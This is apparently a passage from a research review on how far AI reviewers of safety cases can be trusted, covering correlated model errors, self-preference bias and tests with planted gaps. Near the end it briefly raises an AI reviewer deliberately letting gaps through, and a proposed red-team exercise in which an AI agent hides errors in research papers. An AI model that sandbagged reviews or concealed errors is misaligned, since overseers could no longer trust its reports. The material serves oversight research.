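Suppose the company adds a second reviewer with the same rates. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.631², or about 60%, of the unsupported premises. If their false alarms are also independent, they flag about 12% of the supported ones. If both reviewers then pass all ten premises, the chance that all ten are supported is about 34%. But if the second reviewer makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the two together still catch 36.9% of the unsupported premises, and the second clean review adds no evidence.

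Real reviewers are somewhere in between. If the correlation between their misses is ρ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both miss exactly the same premises, the chance that both miss an unsupported premise is:

0.631² + ρ × 0.631 × 0.369

The chance that at least one of the two reviewers detects the problem is about 56% for a correlation of 0.2 and 49% for a correlation of 0.5. A second reviewer is worth having at either level, but adds less than if the reviewers were independent.

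The difference grows with more reviewers. If the eleven systems that Litvak tested had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 planted errors between them, but they caught only 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so a company that wants a second opinion should probably get it from a different model.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared these options directly, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 caught 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The raw outputs of the same-model reviews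 are also missing, so that side of the comparison is hard to check.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

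Researchers often summarise shared errors as an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three studies made this calculation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of models to check product information for online shops.

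| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| 10 judges built from five smaller open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 9 models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last panel had the most accurate judges, at 91% to 93%, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Adding more judges wouldn't help much, because with an average correlation of 0.56, the formula never gives more than 1.8 effective judges.

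Unanimous agreement can be misleading. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges with similar accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of the items they all agreed on. The answer key was a majority vote of 100 people, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been the people's mistakes. But disagreements about the key can't fully explain why such different models so often chose the same answer.

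A company can also exaggerate its evidence by counting every model's vote separately. If ten models review 40 premises, the sample size is 40, not 400. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of answers in repeated samples of 100 questions. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples when they counted every vote separately, and in 52% when they counted each question once.

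Mixing strong and weak models made errors less correlated, but it didn't always improve the verdict. A majority vote of the three strongest models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a panel of eleven strong and weak models. Majority voting is also a poor way to look for gaps, because the company should look into shared accounts even if only one of eleven reviewers asks about them.

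Results from two papers suggest that the best second reviewer for an AI-reviewed safety case may be a person, since human experts may add more variety than another model would. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models that assessed cancer research papers tended to name the same limitations as one another, while experts tended to name different ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers mostly flagged different paragraphs of the same papers.

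### Whether AI reviewers favour AI-written text

A clean review is also weaker evidence if the reviewer is biased towards the author. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open models on 9,312 comparisons between answers. On average, an answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges, and the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across families. Judges also found text from their own family more predictable, which may explain much of the preference. But the order of the answers had a larger effect, since swapping it changed the winner in 55% of comparisons.

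Other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own text after controlling for quality, but some weaker models showed no such bias and one underrated its own text. The study of university proofs found that graders barely favoured proofs from their own model family.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. The models preferred their own text by 1.9 percentage points more than expected, which could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a preference of up to about 4 points. All five models strongly preferred AI-written text in general. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

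Using a reviewer from another company might therefore remove a preference for one model family, but not a preference for AI-written prose that is shared across families. It isn't clear that this shared preference makes reviewers overlook gaps, because choosing a product description is very different from checking evidence. Researchers could test this by planting the same gap in human-written and AI-written versions of an argument and comparing how often reviewers find it.

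Sharing the author's mistakes is a more direct danger than sharing its taste. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, wrong answers were marked right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. As a result, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. An AI reviewer that shares the author's belief that validation on one model carries over to another will likewise pass the grader claim.

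### How to test a reviewer first

A company can replace the borrowed rates by testing its own reviewer. It could start with a repaired version of the chatbot's safety case and make four copies, each with one gap:

| Kind of gap | How to plant it | What the reviewer must notice |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | Delete the filter's test results but keep the claim that it works | Nothing supports the filter claim |
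| Hidden premise | Delete the comparison between test questions and patients' questions | The argument needs the two to be similar |
| Insufficient evidence | Replace the grader's validation study with one on another model's answers | The study doesn't cover this chatbot |
| Omitted consideration | Delete every mention of long conversations | Nobody has considered long conversations |

The reviewer should see one copy at a time, mixed with intact cases, without knowing which are intact. Planting a single gap makes the result easier to interpret. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted four errors in each flawed paper and couldn't determine whether the other errors affected whether each one was detected.

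The company should report a separate detection rate for each kind of gap. A reviewer that caught every bare claim and no omitted considerations could still have a high average if the test contained mostly bare claims. The gaps should also vary in difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* graded its errors as subtle, clear or blatant, and most capable systems caught more of the blatant ones.

Before the test, experts should confirm that each gap is real and that a competent reviewer could find it. Alharbi checked that all 145 planted errors were detectable, then finalized the answer key. A model was credited with detecting an error only if its review identified where the error was and what was wrong. The two models caught 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to verify claims. When a safety case omits a consideration, the text may contain no clue to it, so several experts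 could separately list the hazards they would expect the case to cover.

Experts also need shared rules for deciding which gaps are serious. In the study by Fox and colleagues, two models that graded the importance of clinical details without written rules agreed poorly, with a kappa of only 0.18. A different pair of models, using written rules on a larger set of details, reached 0.66. Two clinicians later used the same rules on separate sets of findings, and neither differed from the existing grades by more than one level.

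A case that experts consider intact may still have gaps, so someone has to check the reviewer's objections before counting them as false alarms. If the reviewer finds a gap that the experts overlooked, the company should add it to the answer key and rescore every reviewer.

The test also needs enough planted gaps. To be 95% confident that a reviewer catches at least 96% of one kind of gap, the company would need to plant 74 and have the reviewer catch them all. Testing all four kinds would take 296. A test with ten gaps could expose a bad reviewer but couldn't show that a reviewer was good enough for the ten-premise argument above.

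Planted gaps may also be easier to find than the ones an AI author leaves after training has removed its more obvious mistakes. The test should therefore include real safety cases, some written by AI, that experts have already reviewed at length. It could use Google DeepMind's case and the ten defeaters that outside reviewers added to it.

Test results may not carry over to new material. With the same detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 18% of the citation errors planted in astrophysics papers and 58% of those planted in machine-learning papers. Fox and colleagues found that none of their cut-offs for flagging a note carried over from their test set to real notes. A company that tests its reviewer on chatbots should test it again before using it on other systems, such as an AI agent that runs laboratory equipment. It should also repeat the test when the model changes. Such changes can be hard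 to notice because, as Litvak points out, providers sometimes update models without renaming them.

A reviewer might also let gaps through on purpose, in which case its test results would be a poor guide to how it behaves in real reviews.

### Proposed tests of automated safety research

Tests of this kind have so far mostly used scientific papers, clinical notes and code. Bowkis and colleagues propose several that are closer to AI safety research. In one, a red team instructs an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team tries to find them with AI help. This would produce a catalogue of the errors that each kind of review misses. The red team could also hide an error in how the papers' results fit together, which tests of single documents can't cover.

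Bowkis and colleagues suggest two other ways to deal with the lack of answer keys. Researchers could use tasks that experts find easy to judge but other people find hard, then measure how much AI assistance helps the non-experts. They could also use research projects completed after a model's training data ends, because the outcomes are known but the model can't have memorised them. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing whether agents can predict groups of related events, which would show how well they combine pieces of evidence whose errors are linked. They list all of these ideas as future work and report no results.

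A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *agenda reflection testing automated alignment*, describes a 2025 plan to test human reviewers by giving AI safety researchers faulty research, or a faulty model, without telling them about the fault. If they missed fairly simple flaws, there would be little reason to trust them with subtler ones. The post's author now thinks the experiment mostly wouldn't work as designed, though a similar one might, and calls the agenda mostly inactive.

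The post names a study by Marks and colleagues as the closest existing work. In that study, several teams investigated a model that the researchers had tampered with. The study tested methods for examining a model's internal workings, not whether people can judge the quality of AI-written research. No published results from the LessWrong proposal or from the tests that Bowkis and colleagues suggest have surfaced so far.
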